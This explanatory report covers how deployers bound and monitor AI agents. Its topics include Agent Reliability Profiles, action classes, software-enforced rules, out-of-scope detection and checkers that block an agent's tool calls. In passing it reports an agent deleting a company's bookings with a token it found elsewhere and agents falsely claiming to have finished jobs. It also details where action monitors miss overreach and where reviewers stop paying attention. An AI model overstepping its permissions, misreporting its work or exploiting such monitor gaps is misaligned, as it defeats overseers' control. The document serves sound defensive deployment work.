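After the legal check, the shop has a list of tasks its agent may do and a list of tasks it may not. Neither list is specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, "The agent handles refunds up to 100 euros" doesn't specify who steps in when the agent gets stuck, what else its payment tool can do, or what stops it from paying more.

MLCommons (2025), a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, put a similar case to its members, asking which evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from MLCommons and several partners, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document that describes one deployed agent and the evidence for its limits. They wrote the format for banks but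 think other industries could use it if those industries' experts supplied the list of domains.

### The four parts of the claim

An Agent Reliability Profile is built around one sentence: this agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, within a stated operational design domain (ODD), for stated classes of action, under stated controls. For a deployment D, Hsu and colleagues write the scope of the claim as

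S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Each part can turn out to be false in its own way.

| Part | What it states | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| T, autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, and who takes over when it can't continue | Logs show that staff approve everything without looking |
| O, operational design domain | The use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | The agent carries on after leaving the domain |
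| A⁺ and A⁻, action classes | What the agent may and may not do | The agent's login allows an action outside A⁺ |
| C, controls | What contains the agent | A control in the documents is missing from the running system |

The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2, a person approves every action that matters. At T3, the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or a listed warning sign appears.

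A deployment's tier depends on what people actually do. If reviewers approve every proposal by reflex, Hsu and colleagues count the deployment as T3 even if its settings require approval. To check for this, testers can slip harmless but wrong proposals into the queue, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Nobody has yet established what catch rate is good enough.

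The full Profile adds the evidence, an expiry rule, the issuer's identity and a set of pass-or-fail conditions called floors. A failed floor blocks the Profile, however well the agent does on average. The evidence for each part has one of three levels: the firm's own documents and settings (Level 1), the firm's own tests (Level 2) or tests by an independent assessor (Level 3). The Profile's overall level is the lowest of the four parts' levels, so a bank gets Level 1 if it has only documented its controls, even if an independent assessor tested everything else.

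### Why use and action are separate

For the domain, Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, with ten in financial crime and compliance, eight in retail banking, seven in lending, seven in internal work such as software development, six in markets, five in wealth management, five in insurance and treasury combined, and four in payments. These use cases are much narrower than Khlaaf's sectors; "dispute resolution" and "mortgage origination" are typical.

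A second list covers actions. It has twelve classes, arranged mainly by how hard an action is to undo.

| Class | Example | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Search transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile accounts in memory | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email for someone to send | Yes |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Yes |
| A5 Write to internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
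| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it can increase other risks |
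| A12 Delegate | Create further agents | It extends what the agent can do |

Use cases such as fraud detection don't specify which actions an agent may take, and keeping use cases and actions in separate lists solves this problem. A bank can permit fraud detection with A1, so that the agent can read transactions, and prohibit A7 and A8, so that it can't write to customers or block their cards. A single combined list would need up to 52 × 12 = 624 entries to offer the same choices, and up to 12 more for every new use case.

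The two lists also need different kinds of checking. An auditor can compare the permitted actions with the access rights that the bank's computer systems already record, but checking the use case means working out what the agent was trying to do.

Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They treat reading as having no side effects and exclude data leaks and theft, which leaves a gap in the ranking. They partly fill it by recording the sensitivity of the data separately, which matters for work like retrieving the patient records in Anthropic's sample.

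A group of agents needs one combined entry. If one agent retrieves account details, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move funds even though no single agent can.

### A coding agent's claim, line by line

The draft's first worked example is an imagined coding agent at a bank. The claim is that the agent is reliable at T2, in internal software development, for reading, analysing, drafting and opening pull requests (proposed code changes that wait for review). Three controls apply: a person approves each merge, the agent's access token grants only the repository rights the agent needs, and a log records everything the agent does.

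Under this autonomy tier, the agent plans and carries out multi-step coding work. A person approves any merge into a protected branch and any deployment.

The domain line covers a set of internal services and their repositories, build system, issue tracker, review process and tests. It excludes the bank's public website, which "coding" would have included.

The agent may read code, run tests, draft code, and open or comment on pull requests. Running tests can cause harm because a test executes code, possibly code the agent has just written, and that code can do whatever the machine's permissions allow. None of the three controls isolates the machine. Sandboxing is in the draft's catalogue of 55 controls, and a real deployment should probably add it.

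**Prohibited actions.** The agent may not merge, deploy, change access controls or branch protection, alter the build pipeline's configuration, or access secrets such as passwords. The agent that deleted PocketOS's bookings used a token it had found in an unrelated file, which would have broken the rule against accessing secrets. A limited repository token does not stop an agent from using a more powerful one it finds elsewhere, so the three controls might not have prevented the incident, even though it would have proved the claim false.

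**Floors.** During testing, the agent must not attempt a catastrophic action or leave its tools in an unrecoverable state. It must also recognise work outside its domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold". The example gives no figure for this threshold, and a real Profile would need one before an agent could fail this floor.

**Out of scope.** The claim does not cover customer-facing systems, changes that affect access control or production deployment, work above T2, or the same agent with looser controls. "Out of scope" means the bank has no evidence about these uses, whereas a "prohibited" action is one the agent must be unable to take.

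The claim is valid for one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially. A Profile ordinarily becomes void if the deployment gains a new domain, a more consequential class of action or new access, or loses a critical control. Each Profile must also list the changes that require only partial retesting.

### Platforms and unanswered questions

Some firms let their staff assemble agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. The domain of such a platform is "open by construction" because its users choose the tools session by session and constantly create new agents. One Profile for the whole platform would therefore be too broad to limit anything.

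The draft proposes a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets upper limits on what agents can do instead of specifying a domain. No agent on the platform can exceed a certain tier without passing a stated gate. The software itself blocks certain actions, so these limits don't depend on policy alone, and no session can reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample to any of these limits proves the profile's claim false. Each agent still gets its own Profile, which becomes void if the platform's Profile becomes void.

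The baseline covers only containment and provides no evidence that any agent does its work well. It also doesn't list tasks. Where people can build an agent for almost any task, the remaining limits are on autonomy, actions and data. Because so much depends on the platform, one false claim about it undermines the Profile of every agent built there.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A Profile describes an agent at one moment, though agents keep changing, and test environments leave out much of the complexity of real use. At Levels 1 and 2, firms assess themselves and have an incentive to rate themselves generously. The lists will need updating, and other frameworks have to cover fairness, data governance and cybersecurity. Banks with old computer systems may not be able to list every tool their agents can reach.

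It is also unknown whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. The draft makes such agreement the success criterion for the first of its five planned phases, and proposes to test it by having different reviewers classify the same example deployments.

Reviewers might classify some of the retail agent's actions differently. Changing a delivery address could count as an update to internal records (A5) or, because it redirects goods, as a bounded transaction (A8). A refund moves funds (A9), but a reviewer might classify a small one as a bounded transaction. If an ordinary chat reply counts as external communication (A7), then nearly every customer service agent needs permission for a class that the draft marks as hard to reverse. A supervisor comparing two shops' Profiles could easily mistake these differences in classification for differences in what the agents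 do.

### An envelope built from an ontology

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* divides its operational envelope differently. It derives most of the parts from an *ontology*, a formal description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. The envelope is

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

where Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject domains, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations and Λ the autonomy level.

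The paper's example is an agent working as a compliance analyst at a financial company. The agent may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report with the authorities and escalate cases, but may not approve loans or execute trades. Its domains are money laundering, identity checks and sanctions. It must never tell a customer that it has reported them, and must always verify a person's identity before opening their account details.

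Hsu and colleagues' second example, an agent that triages money-laundering alerts, does similar work but is not allowed to file reports. Either agent could suit a particular firm. A formal envelope records the limits a firm has set, but someone still has to decide what those limits should be.

A tester checks compliance by going through the agent's record step by step. At every step, the action must be in Π, the subject must be within Σ, and the step must satisfy every rule in Φ and Γ. This is more precise than the wording of most company policies, but rules about the order of steps can be hard to check this way. A single step doesn't show whether the agent verified a customer's identity before opening the account, unless the record of that step includes what came earlier.

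The envelope has no separate place for controls, so it can forbid the agent to approve loans without specifying what would prevent such approvals. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* includes one control in its own envelope, a limit on how long the agent may run before a checkpoint.

The ontology is also meant to generate the tests. In a pilot, its tests covered 48.3 percent of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for tests built around imagined customers. The advantage over asking a language model for tests was not statistically significant. The framework's standard for certification is at least 95 percent coverage, and no agent in the pilot reached the 95 percent pass rate needed for automatic approval. One of the two authors founded the company that develops the platform. The envelope is a useful way to write down a limit,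 but the pilot doesn't show that the ontology can generate enough tests to support that limit.

### Fitting the tools to the task class

With both formats, the deployer must decide which tools each task class needs. In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents that help run a simulated data centre liquid-cooling system and a simulated power grid.

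The paper defines a task class by three choices instead of using everyday labels such as "diagnosis", whose meaning varies between fields. The agent either reports something or acts. The task concerns either the present or the future. The target is a signal that sensors measure, a hidden state that they don't measure, or the mechanism behind the system's behaviour. These choices give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 classes. Diagnosis, for example, becomes reporting on a present mechanism.

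The researchers then defined five levels of provision, each including everything below it:

- **K1:** only the task itself
- **K2:** manuals and other fixed documents
- **K3:** sensor readings and logs
- **K4:** the system's layout and physical laws
- **K5:** a simulator for trying out actions

They wrote ten tasks for each of the 24 combinations of system and class, 240 in all, and ran the same GPT-5.4 agent on every task three times at each level. The table shows three of these combinations. A perfect score is 1.

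| System | Task class | K3 | K4 | K5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Act, future, mechanism | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Power grid | Report, present, mechanism | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Liquid cooling | Report, present, hidden state | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Giving the agent more resources helped in the first class of tasks, made no difference in the second and hurt in the third. In one task from the third class, the agent must estimate the current temperature of a metal plate that has no sensor. When the simulator was available, the agent tended to run hypothetical scenarios instead of reading the trend in the data it already had.

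The researchers used half of the tasks to choose a level for each class. On those tasks, 9 of the 24 combinations scored best below full provision. That half had only five tasks per class, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. When the researchers chose the levels again using the other half, 10 of the 24 choices changed.

Compared with full provision, giving each class its chosen level used 14 percent fewer tokens (units of text) on new cooling tasks and 12 percent fewer on new grid tasks. Accuracy was about the same for cooling (0.67, compared with 0.65 under full provision) but lower for the grid (0.76, compared with 0.81). A deployer therefore can't assume that removing tools won't reduce accuracy, and has to measure the effect on its own tasks.

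Lin and colleagues enforced each level by leaving the higher-level tools out of the agent's tool registry, much as the shop removed the refund tool from its ordinary chat. Unlike the refund tool, the extra tools in the study mostly supplied information, so the results concern accuracy and cost rather than the harm a payment tool could do. The study's most accurate method for cooling also gave the agent full provision whenever it failed its own check. That may be sensible for a simulator, but an agent should not get access to a payment tool because it failed a check.

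The study also gives some idea of how consistently people might apply a formal list. Three language models from different companies used written definitions to sort 1,220 research papers into the same twelve classes. All three agreed on only 46 percent of the papers. Precise definitions therefore don't guarantee agreement, although papers are in some ways harder to classify than deployments.

### Rules that software can check

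A tool that suits the task can still allow too much. The retail agent needs a refund tool, but having one doesn't limit how much the agent can refund. Deployers usually fix this with a rule, such as Hong and colleagues' example "refunds above $50 require approval", which they can put in the agent's instructions or build into the tool.

Hong and colleagues examined the rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records agent, whose rules a language model had written. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74 percent), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

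An agent using GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 percent of airline tasks when the rules were only in its instructions. With the checks in place, it broke none, because the software rejected every call that violated a rule. The airline agent's success rate rose slightly with the checks, from 68 to 70 percent, which could be chance, and the in-car assistant's rose from 59 to 72 percent. A rejected call comes with an explanation, which may help the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

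Code could not enforce rules about tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, or anything that takes common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and only a reader can judge whether a customer has asked. The developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". That would be easy to enforce, but the agent could then not compensate a customer who asked for "something for my trouble".

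### The retail agent's bound in full

The shop now writes its own claim in Hsu and colleagues' format. All the details are invented. The format allows only one tier per deployment, and most of the agent's work fits T3. But the shop wants its staff to approve every refund for a missing parcel, so the agent drafts those refunds and the staff make the payments.

| Part | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
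| T | T3. The agent completes permitted tasks alone and passes listed exceptions to the staff. Nothing changes until they reply. |
| O: setting | Customers who have logged in to the shop's website, asking about their own orders |
| O: permitted tasks | 1. Report an order's contents, status or expected delivery date<br>2. Change the delivery to a saved address before the order leaves the warehouse<br>3. Change it to a new address before then, for orders up to 300 euros<br>4. Refund a broken or wrong item, up to 100 euros per order<br>5. Draft a refund for a missing parcel |
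| O: exceptions for staff | Orders paid for with a gift card, and refund claims involving several orders |
| O: excluded tasks | Exchanges, product advice, and assessing or recommending customers for instalments |
| A⁺ | Read orders and saved addresses, reply to the customer, change a delivery address, refund a card, draft a refund for staff |
| A⁻ | Pay any other account, delete orders, contact third parties, browse the web, run its own code, change permissions, create other agents |
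| C | The order lookup uses a read-only account that shows only this customer's orders.<br>The refund tool exists only in sessions that start from the refund form. It pays only the original card and refunds each item once.<br>Software enforces the limits in euros, the warehouse deadline and the gift card rule.<br>The account holder confirms any new address by email.<br>Refunds stop for the day once they reach 2,000 euros.<br>A log records every tool call. |
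| Floors | No refund to the wrong card and no disclosure of another customer's order in any test |
| Validity | Three months, or until the model, prompt, tools or policy changes |

The daily limit is new. The 100-euro ceiling caps the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes, so an agent that misread a policy could repeat the same error all night.

The permitted tasks do not include explaining instalment terms. The shop has no objection to this task but has not tested it yet, so it has no evidence to support that part of the claim.

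An auditor can now test the shop's claim without judging whether the agent is "safe". They could use the agent's database account to try to delete a test order, request a refund of 100.01 euros, or search the log for an address change made after an order left the warehouse. If the deletion or refund goes through, or the log shows such a change, part of the claim is false.

#### Removing the task label

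If the shop deletes only the permitted and excluded tasks from its bound, the agent has the same tools and controls but no statement of what they are for.

| Limit | Does it still bind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 euros per order and 2,000 euros a day | Yes | The payment software checks the amount |
| Refunds go to the original card | Yes | The tool has no field for another destination |
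| Customers see only their own orders | Yes | The database account shows nothing else |
| No assessment for instalments | Partly | The agent can't change anyone's payment terms, but it could still guess from past orders whether a customer will pay |
| Refunds only for broken or wrong items | No | The tool can't tell why a customer wants the money |
| No product advice | No | Advice needs only permission to reply |

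The agent's other limits cap wrong refunds at 2,000 euros a day, with or without the task label. The label mostly affects how often wrong refunds happen. Without it, they could become much more common, because nothing would forbid the agent from refunding every customer who had simply changed their mind.

The shop can turn part of the label into a check. An item that arrived broken must have been delivered, so the refund tool could refuse any order the courier has not recorded as delivered. This would block automatic refunds for most missing parcels, even if customers chose the wrong reason on the form. It would not block refunds for parcels that the courier recorded as delivered but the customer never received.

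No similar check exists for the question about which lamps are safe in a nursery. The agent reads the same order and sends its answer through the same chat window as it would for a question about delivery. Only a person or program that reads the conversation can tell the two questions apart.

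## Recognising which task the agent is doing

A program that reads the retail agent's chats has to work out which kind of question each one contains. Tasks have no equivalent of the ready-made map that lets a car look up its road type from its position, so the shop has to recognise an out-of-class request, one that belongs to none of the permitted classes, from evidence that appears while the agent works.

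### What can stand in for the map

Five kinds of evidence are available, and they arrive at different times.

| Evidence | What it shows | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's words | What the customer is asking for | Before the agent acts | Facts the customer leaves out, such as whether the courier delivered the parcel |
| A declared purpose | The class the customer chose, for example by opening the refund form | Before the session starts | Wrong choices, and requests that no option fits |
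| The agent's plan | The steps the agent proposes | Before the first action, if the agent writes a plan | Steps the agent adds later |
| Tool calls | Each action and its details | Just before the action | The purpose, and any work that needs no tool |
| The whole session | How the requests and actions fit together | Only at the end | The chance to prevent anything |

The most useful evidence for recognising a task depends on its class. Software can recognise an address change with certainty because no other task uses the address tool. Refunds for broken items start from a form, so the form is the most useful evidence for them. For order questions and product advice, only the words of the conversation help.

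Users' messages become harder to interpret as a chat goes on. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains that people save effort by using fragments and pronouns. "And the other one?" could refer to a second parcel or a second refund, so a program that reads only the latest message can't tell which task it refers to.

A plan shows several steps at once, which may make unwanted work easier to spot. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the coding agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well plans reveal out-of-class work. Plans are of little use for the retail agent, since most of its jobs take two or three tool calls.

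### Menus and separate agents

The simplest method is to have the customer choose every task from a fixed menu, extending the idea behind the shop's refund form. Each option opens a separate agent with only that task's tools, so a wrong choice usually wastes time rather than money.

A menu works best when customers know which option they need. It also needs a "something else" option, because otherwise a customer who wants to know which lamps are safe in a nursery will pick whichever option looks closest.

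### How one product routes requests

Many deployers prefer to let customers type freely and have a model choose the class. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the Agentforce product at Salesforce, describe how Agentforce does this. An agent's builder groups its actions into "subagents", called "topics" until April 2026, and gives each a name and a description. For every new message, a language model reads the names, the descriptions and the conversation so far, then picks one subagent. The agent chooses its next action from that subagent's actions.

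Agentforce also adds a hidden subagent called "Off Topic", which has no actions. The model picks it when no other subagent fits the message. Before the agent replies, another check compares the answer with the chosen subagent's scope.

Kharrat and van Leuken recommend no more than about ten subagents, with clearly different descriptions. They suggest first listing every action, then marking pairs that a model could confuse and putting the actions in each pair in different subagents. Their example, a customer service agent with about a dozen actions, ends up with four subagents: order management, troubleshooting, exchanges and product support.

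In another of their examples, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch. No subagent clearly covers warranties, so the model picks order management as the most likely. The agent looks up the order, finds that the customer bought two watches, and asks which one the question is about.

That is helpful service, but it shows a weakness in using a router to enforce a task bound. The router picks "Off Topic" only if no other class seems to fit, so it can send requests that the deployer meant to exclude to the nearest permitted class. The nursery question mentions a lamp and perhaps an order, so a router could easily send it to order questions. Forbidding product advice in that subagent's instructions wouldn't change the routing, because the model isn't given those instructions when it picks a class. A better solution is to create a "product advice" class with its own description and no actions.

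A router can also leave part of the decision to ordinary code. Salesforce's *Agentforce Example* builds an order support agent with one subagent that checks the customer's identity and another that looks up orders. The model judges what the customer wants, but software blocks the order lookup subagent until a stored value confirms that the customer has entered the right code.

The wording of descriptions can matter a great deal. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a detector that compares each message sent to a coding agent with example sentences of good and bad behaviour. It looks for lapses in the agent's behaviour rather than task classes, but the matching problem is similar. When the examples were general maxims, the detector scored 0.51 on 100 made-up messages, about the same as guessing (0.5). Rewriting the maxims as concrete sentences that resembled real messages raised the score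 to 0.79. The shop might therefore describe a class with sentences like "Where is my parcel?" instead of "order status enquiries".

### Tests of out-of-scope detection

Researchers call requests that fit no supported class "out of scope". *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test set now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 short requests in 150 classes, such as transferring money or telling a joke, and 1,200 that fit none of them. BERT, the most accurate classifier within those classes, labelled 96.9 percent of in-scope requests correctly but caught only 40.3 percent of the out-of-scope ones. The most that any system caught was 66 percent, after training on extra out-of-scope examples.

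Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU*, ran a newer comparison on 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests from the same set. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 15,250 labelled examples. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of classes but no examples, and let it answer that a request was out of scope. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published scores.

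| Measure | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests given the right class | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope requests wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Typical time per request | 2.4 milliseconds | 981 milliseconds |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught far more of the out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa but raised many more false alarms. It also put about 7 percent of in-scope requests in the wrong supported class, compared with about 4 percent for RoBERTa. This kind of error could lead the shop to apply the wrong controls to a permitted task. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and no longer new, so a current one would probably do better.

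RoBERTa and Claude Haiku also differ in how they handle changes to the list of classes. Rodrigues and Vas trained a second RoBERTa on half of the classes and tested it on the other half. It got every request wrong because it can't output a class it wasn't trained on. Claude Haiku scored about 94 percent on both halves. A shop that often revises its task list would have to retrain a classifier like RoBERTa each time, while a language model needs only the new list.

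Paid workers wrote the requests in CLINC150, and real customers' requests may be harder to understand. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-step design on 6,492 real requests to a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small classifier labels every request. If a request looks unlike the classifier's training examples, a language model chooses among the three most likely classes and "out of scope".

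When the language model checked every request, it caught 69.8 percent of the out-of-scope ones, and 50.8 percent of the requests it flagged were actually out of scope. Sending it only the uncertain requests gave about the same overall accuracy, so a deployer can save most of the cost of the second step. The study used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, but its results show how far accuracy on real requests can fall below accuracy on a tidy test set.

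### Why most alarms can be wrong

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if out-of-class requests are rare. Suppose 2 percent of the shop's requests are out of class, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but flags 5 percent of permitted requests. In 1,000 requests, it catches 19 of the 20 that are out of class and flags 49 of the 980 that are permitted. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 percent, are correct.

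In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are out of class, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of permitted requests that it flags,

share of alarms that are right = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 20 percent of requests were out of class, 83 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. This makes published figures easy to misread. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, 18 percent of requests were out of scope, and 84 percent of Claude Haiku's alarms were right. At the shop's 2 percent, with the same error rates, only 33 percent would be right. RoBERTa's figure would fall less, from 98 to 83 percent, because it raises few false alarms. But it would miss 8 of the 20 out-of-class requests, compared with 3 for Claude Haiku.

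The shop should therefore choose based on how bad a missed request is compared with a false alarm. It also has to measure what share of its own requests are out of class, because that share varies widely between deployments. About 68 percent of requests were out of scope in one test set that Zaera and colleagues used, which came from an online gaming company's chatbot.

False alarms also build up when a detector checks every step. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 30 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session with nothing wrong is

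1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

In practice, steps are rarely independent. If an odd product name triggers an alarm once, it may do so every time it appears, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions. The share of sessions with a false alarm is then below 26 percent, but customers in those sessions face repeated interruptions.

### Requests that fit two classes

A detector also needs a correct answer to find, and some requests don't have one. Nandi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Customer Service Chatbots with Context-Aware NLU through Selective Attention*, give an example from Walmart's customer service. "I didn't receive my package" could mean that an order is late, or that the courier recorded a delivery but the customer never got the parcel. Walmart would treat the first as an order question and the second as a possible refund for a missing parcel.

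The order record often makes clear which task the agent is doing, so Nandi and colleagues' classifier uses facts from it, such as whether any items are still undelivered, along with the message. This raised accuracy by 4.8 percent over a version that used only the message, counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among the two ranked most likely. The shop can do the same, since its agent already looks up the order.

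If the record doesn't help, the agent should ask. If it can't ask, it should proceed only if both classes are permitted, and it should follow the controls for the stricter one. The shop also needs a classifier that can return two labels, because one message may contain an order question and a request for product advice. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its platform for building agents, lists ambiguous messages and messages with several requests among the weaknesses of designs built around fixed topics.

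Human labellers struggle with the same cases. At Walmart, labels based on the customer's message alone differed from labels based on the whole conversation in 45 percent of examples. Those examples came from chats that the chatbot couldn't resolve, so the figure for ordinary chats is probably lower. Some differences are also harmless. A customer who writes "contact customer care" is asking for a person, but may turn out to want a refund. Larson and colleagues asked people to write out-of-scope requests and found that only about 69 percent of them were actually out of scope.

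Even rare labelling mistakes can distort a test. Suppose the shop's staff label 1,000 chats, 20 of which are out of class. If they label those 20 correctly but mistakenly mark 1 percent of the permitted chats as out of class, the test set will have about 30 chats with that label. A perfect detector would flag only the 20 real ones, so it would appear to miss a third of the out-of-class chats.

Recognising the task is harder when the list of classes is long. In *REIC*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted Amazon customers' requests using two lists, one with about 70 classes and the other with more than 800 combinations of labels. Their best system scored 0.572 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.227 without examples. Newer models should do better, but the shop's short list is easier for any model.

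### Judging each action against the session so far

A request can look permitted while the agent's actions go beyond it, so some systems also check tool calls as they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The model checks whether the user authorised an action. Checking whether the action belongs to a permitted class is slightly different but uses the same evidence.

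The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made it worse at catching actions that went too far, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge.

The model does not check file reads, or file edits inside the project. For other actions, a quick first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about anything it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent of them.

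The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Together, the stages missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

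Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent gives an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent checks. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the checker is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 checks, so someone would have to read the blocked actions to see whether they should have been blocked.

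A model can also judge a session after it ends, but it may do so poorly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could find customer service sessions in which the agent wrongly claimed to have finished the job. None scored above 0.65, where guessing gets 0.5, while simple word-based classifiers reached 0.83. Recognising a task class may be easier than spotting a false claim, but the shop should test a session judge before relying on it.

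Whoever judges which task an agent is doing needs access to the session. The model's supplier often lacks this access. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session. A payment company sees even less, perhaps only an order number and an amount. The deployer is best placed to recognise the task because it can see the chat, the form, the order record and every tool call. A deployer that wants a supplier's help could attach a session number and the declared task class to each request.

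### What to do after an alarm

Recognising an out-of-class request helps only if it leads to a response. The agent can ask a question, refuse, hand the customer to a person or stop the session.

The table gives invented costs for the shop, using the detector that raises 68 alarms per 1,000 requests, 49 of them false.

| Response | What it costs | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | €0.20 per alarm, for the customer's time | €14 |
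| Refuse | €3 per false alarm, because customers with valid requests phone or give up | €147 |
| Hand over | €4 per alarm, for staff time | €272 |
| Stop | €6 per alarm, because staff must contact the customer and check for unfinished changes | €408 |

**Asking** the user takes little effort and suits vague requests. When Claude Code stops itself, 13 percent of the time it does so to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But asking doesn't resolve every case, and customers tire of repeating themselves. Microsoft describes traditional chatbots that ask the customer to rephrase, then hand over to a person if two prompts haven't helped.

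Refusing works when the request is clearly excluded and the customer can easily get help elsewhere. For example, the agent can send a customer who wants product advice to the lamp's safety information. Refusing to handle a valid refund claim is much worse, because the customer may think the shop has rejected the claim.

The usual fallback at the retail agent's tier, T3, is to hand over to staff. Hsu and colleagues warn that the risk lies in the handover. Staff need to know what the customer asked for and what the agent has already changed, or they may issue a second refund.

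Too many false alarms can also make the staff careless. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so the shop's staff might block more, but they would probably also become less attentive as false alarms increased.

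Stopping the session makes sense when another step could do damage, for example when the agent tries to delete an order. For less serious problems, the system can block one action and let the agent continue. Claude Code's checker returns its reason for a block to the agent, which can then try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

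The shop decides to have the agent first ask the customer to choose between the permitted tasks and "something else". If the answers clear up 44 of the 49 false alarms and the other 24 alarms go to the staff, the total cost is about 110 euros per 1,000 requests, compared with 272 euros for handing over every alarm immediately.

Before switching the detector on, the shop tests it on past chats. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 out-of-class requests. Even if the detector caught 19 of them, the shop could be 95 percent confident only that the true catch rate is at least 78 percent. The shop therefore searches its records for 200 more out-of-class requests to measure what share the detector catches, and uses the random chats to measure false alarms.

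Once the detector is running, its misses are harder to find than its false alarms, because users don't complain when they get an answer. One in every 932 unflagged requests is a miss, so staff who read 50 random unflagged chats a week would find one about every 19 weeks. The shop instead has them read the 50 unflagged chats that the detector came closest to flagging.

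## Handling tasks that change or combine within a session

The shop's detector labels requests one at a time, but a chat can contain several requests, and one request can involve several kinds of work. A task transition is a move from one task class to another within a session. An agent can make one at any message or tool call, whereas a car changes road type at known exits.

### Four ways a task can change

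Transitions start in different places, which affects when a deployer can check them.

| What happens | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the goal | A customer asks where a parcel is, then wants it sent to another address | In the user's new message |
| One assignment needs several classes (a compound task) | A manager asks a general-purpose agent to compare couriers' prices online, update the budget and email the cheapest courier | In the assignment, before work starts |
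| The agent takes a side step | A coding agent searches the web for an error message, then returns to the code | In a tool call that the user didn't ask for |
| The work shifts by small steps | A question about an order slowly becomes a request for product advice | Only in the session as a whole |

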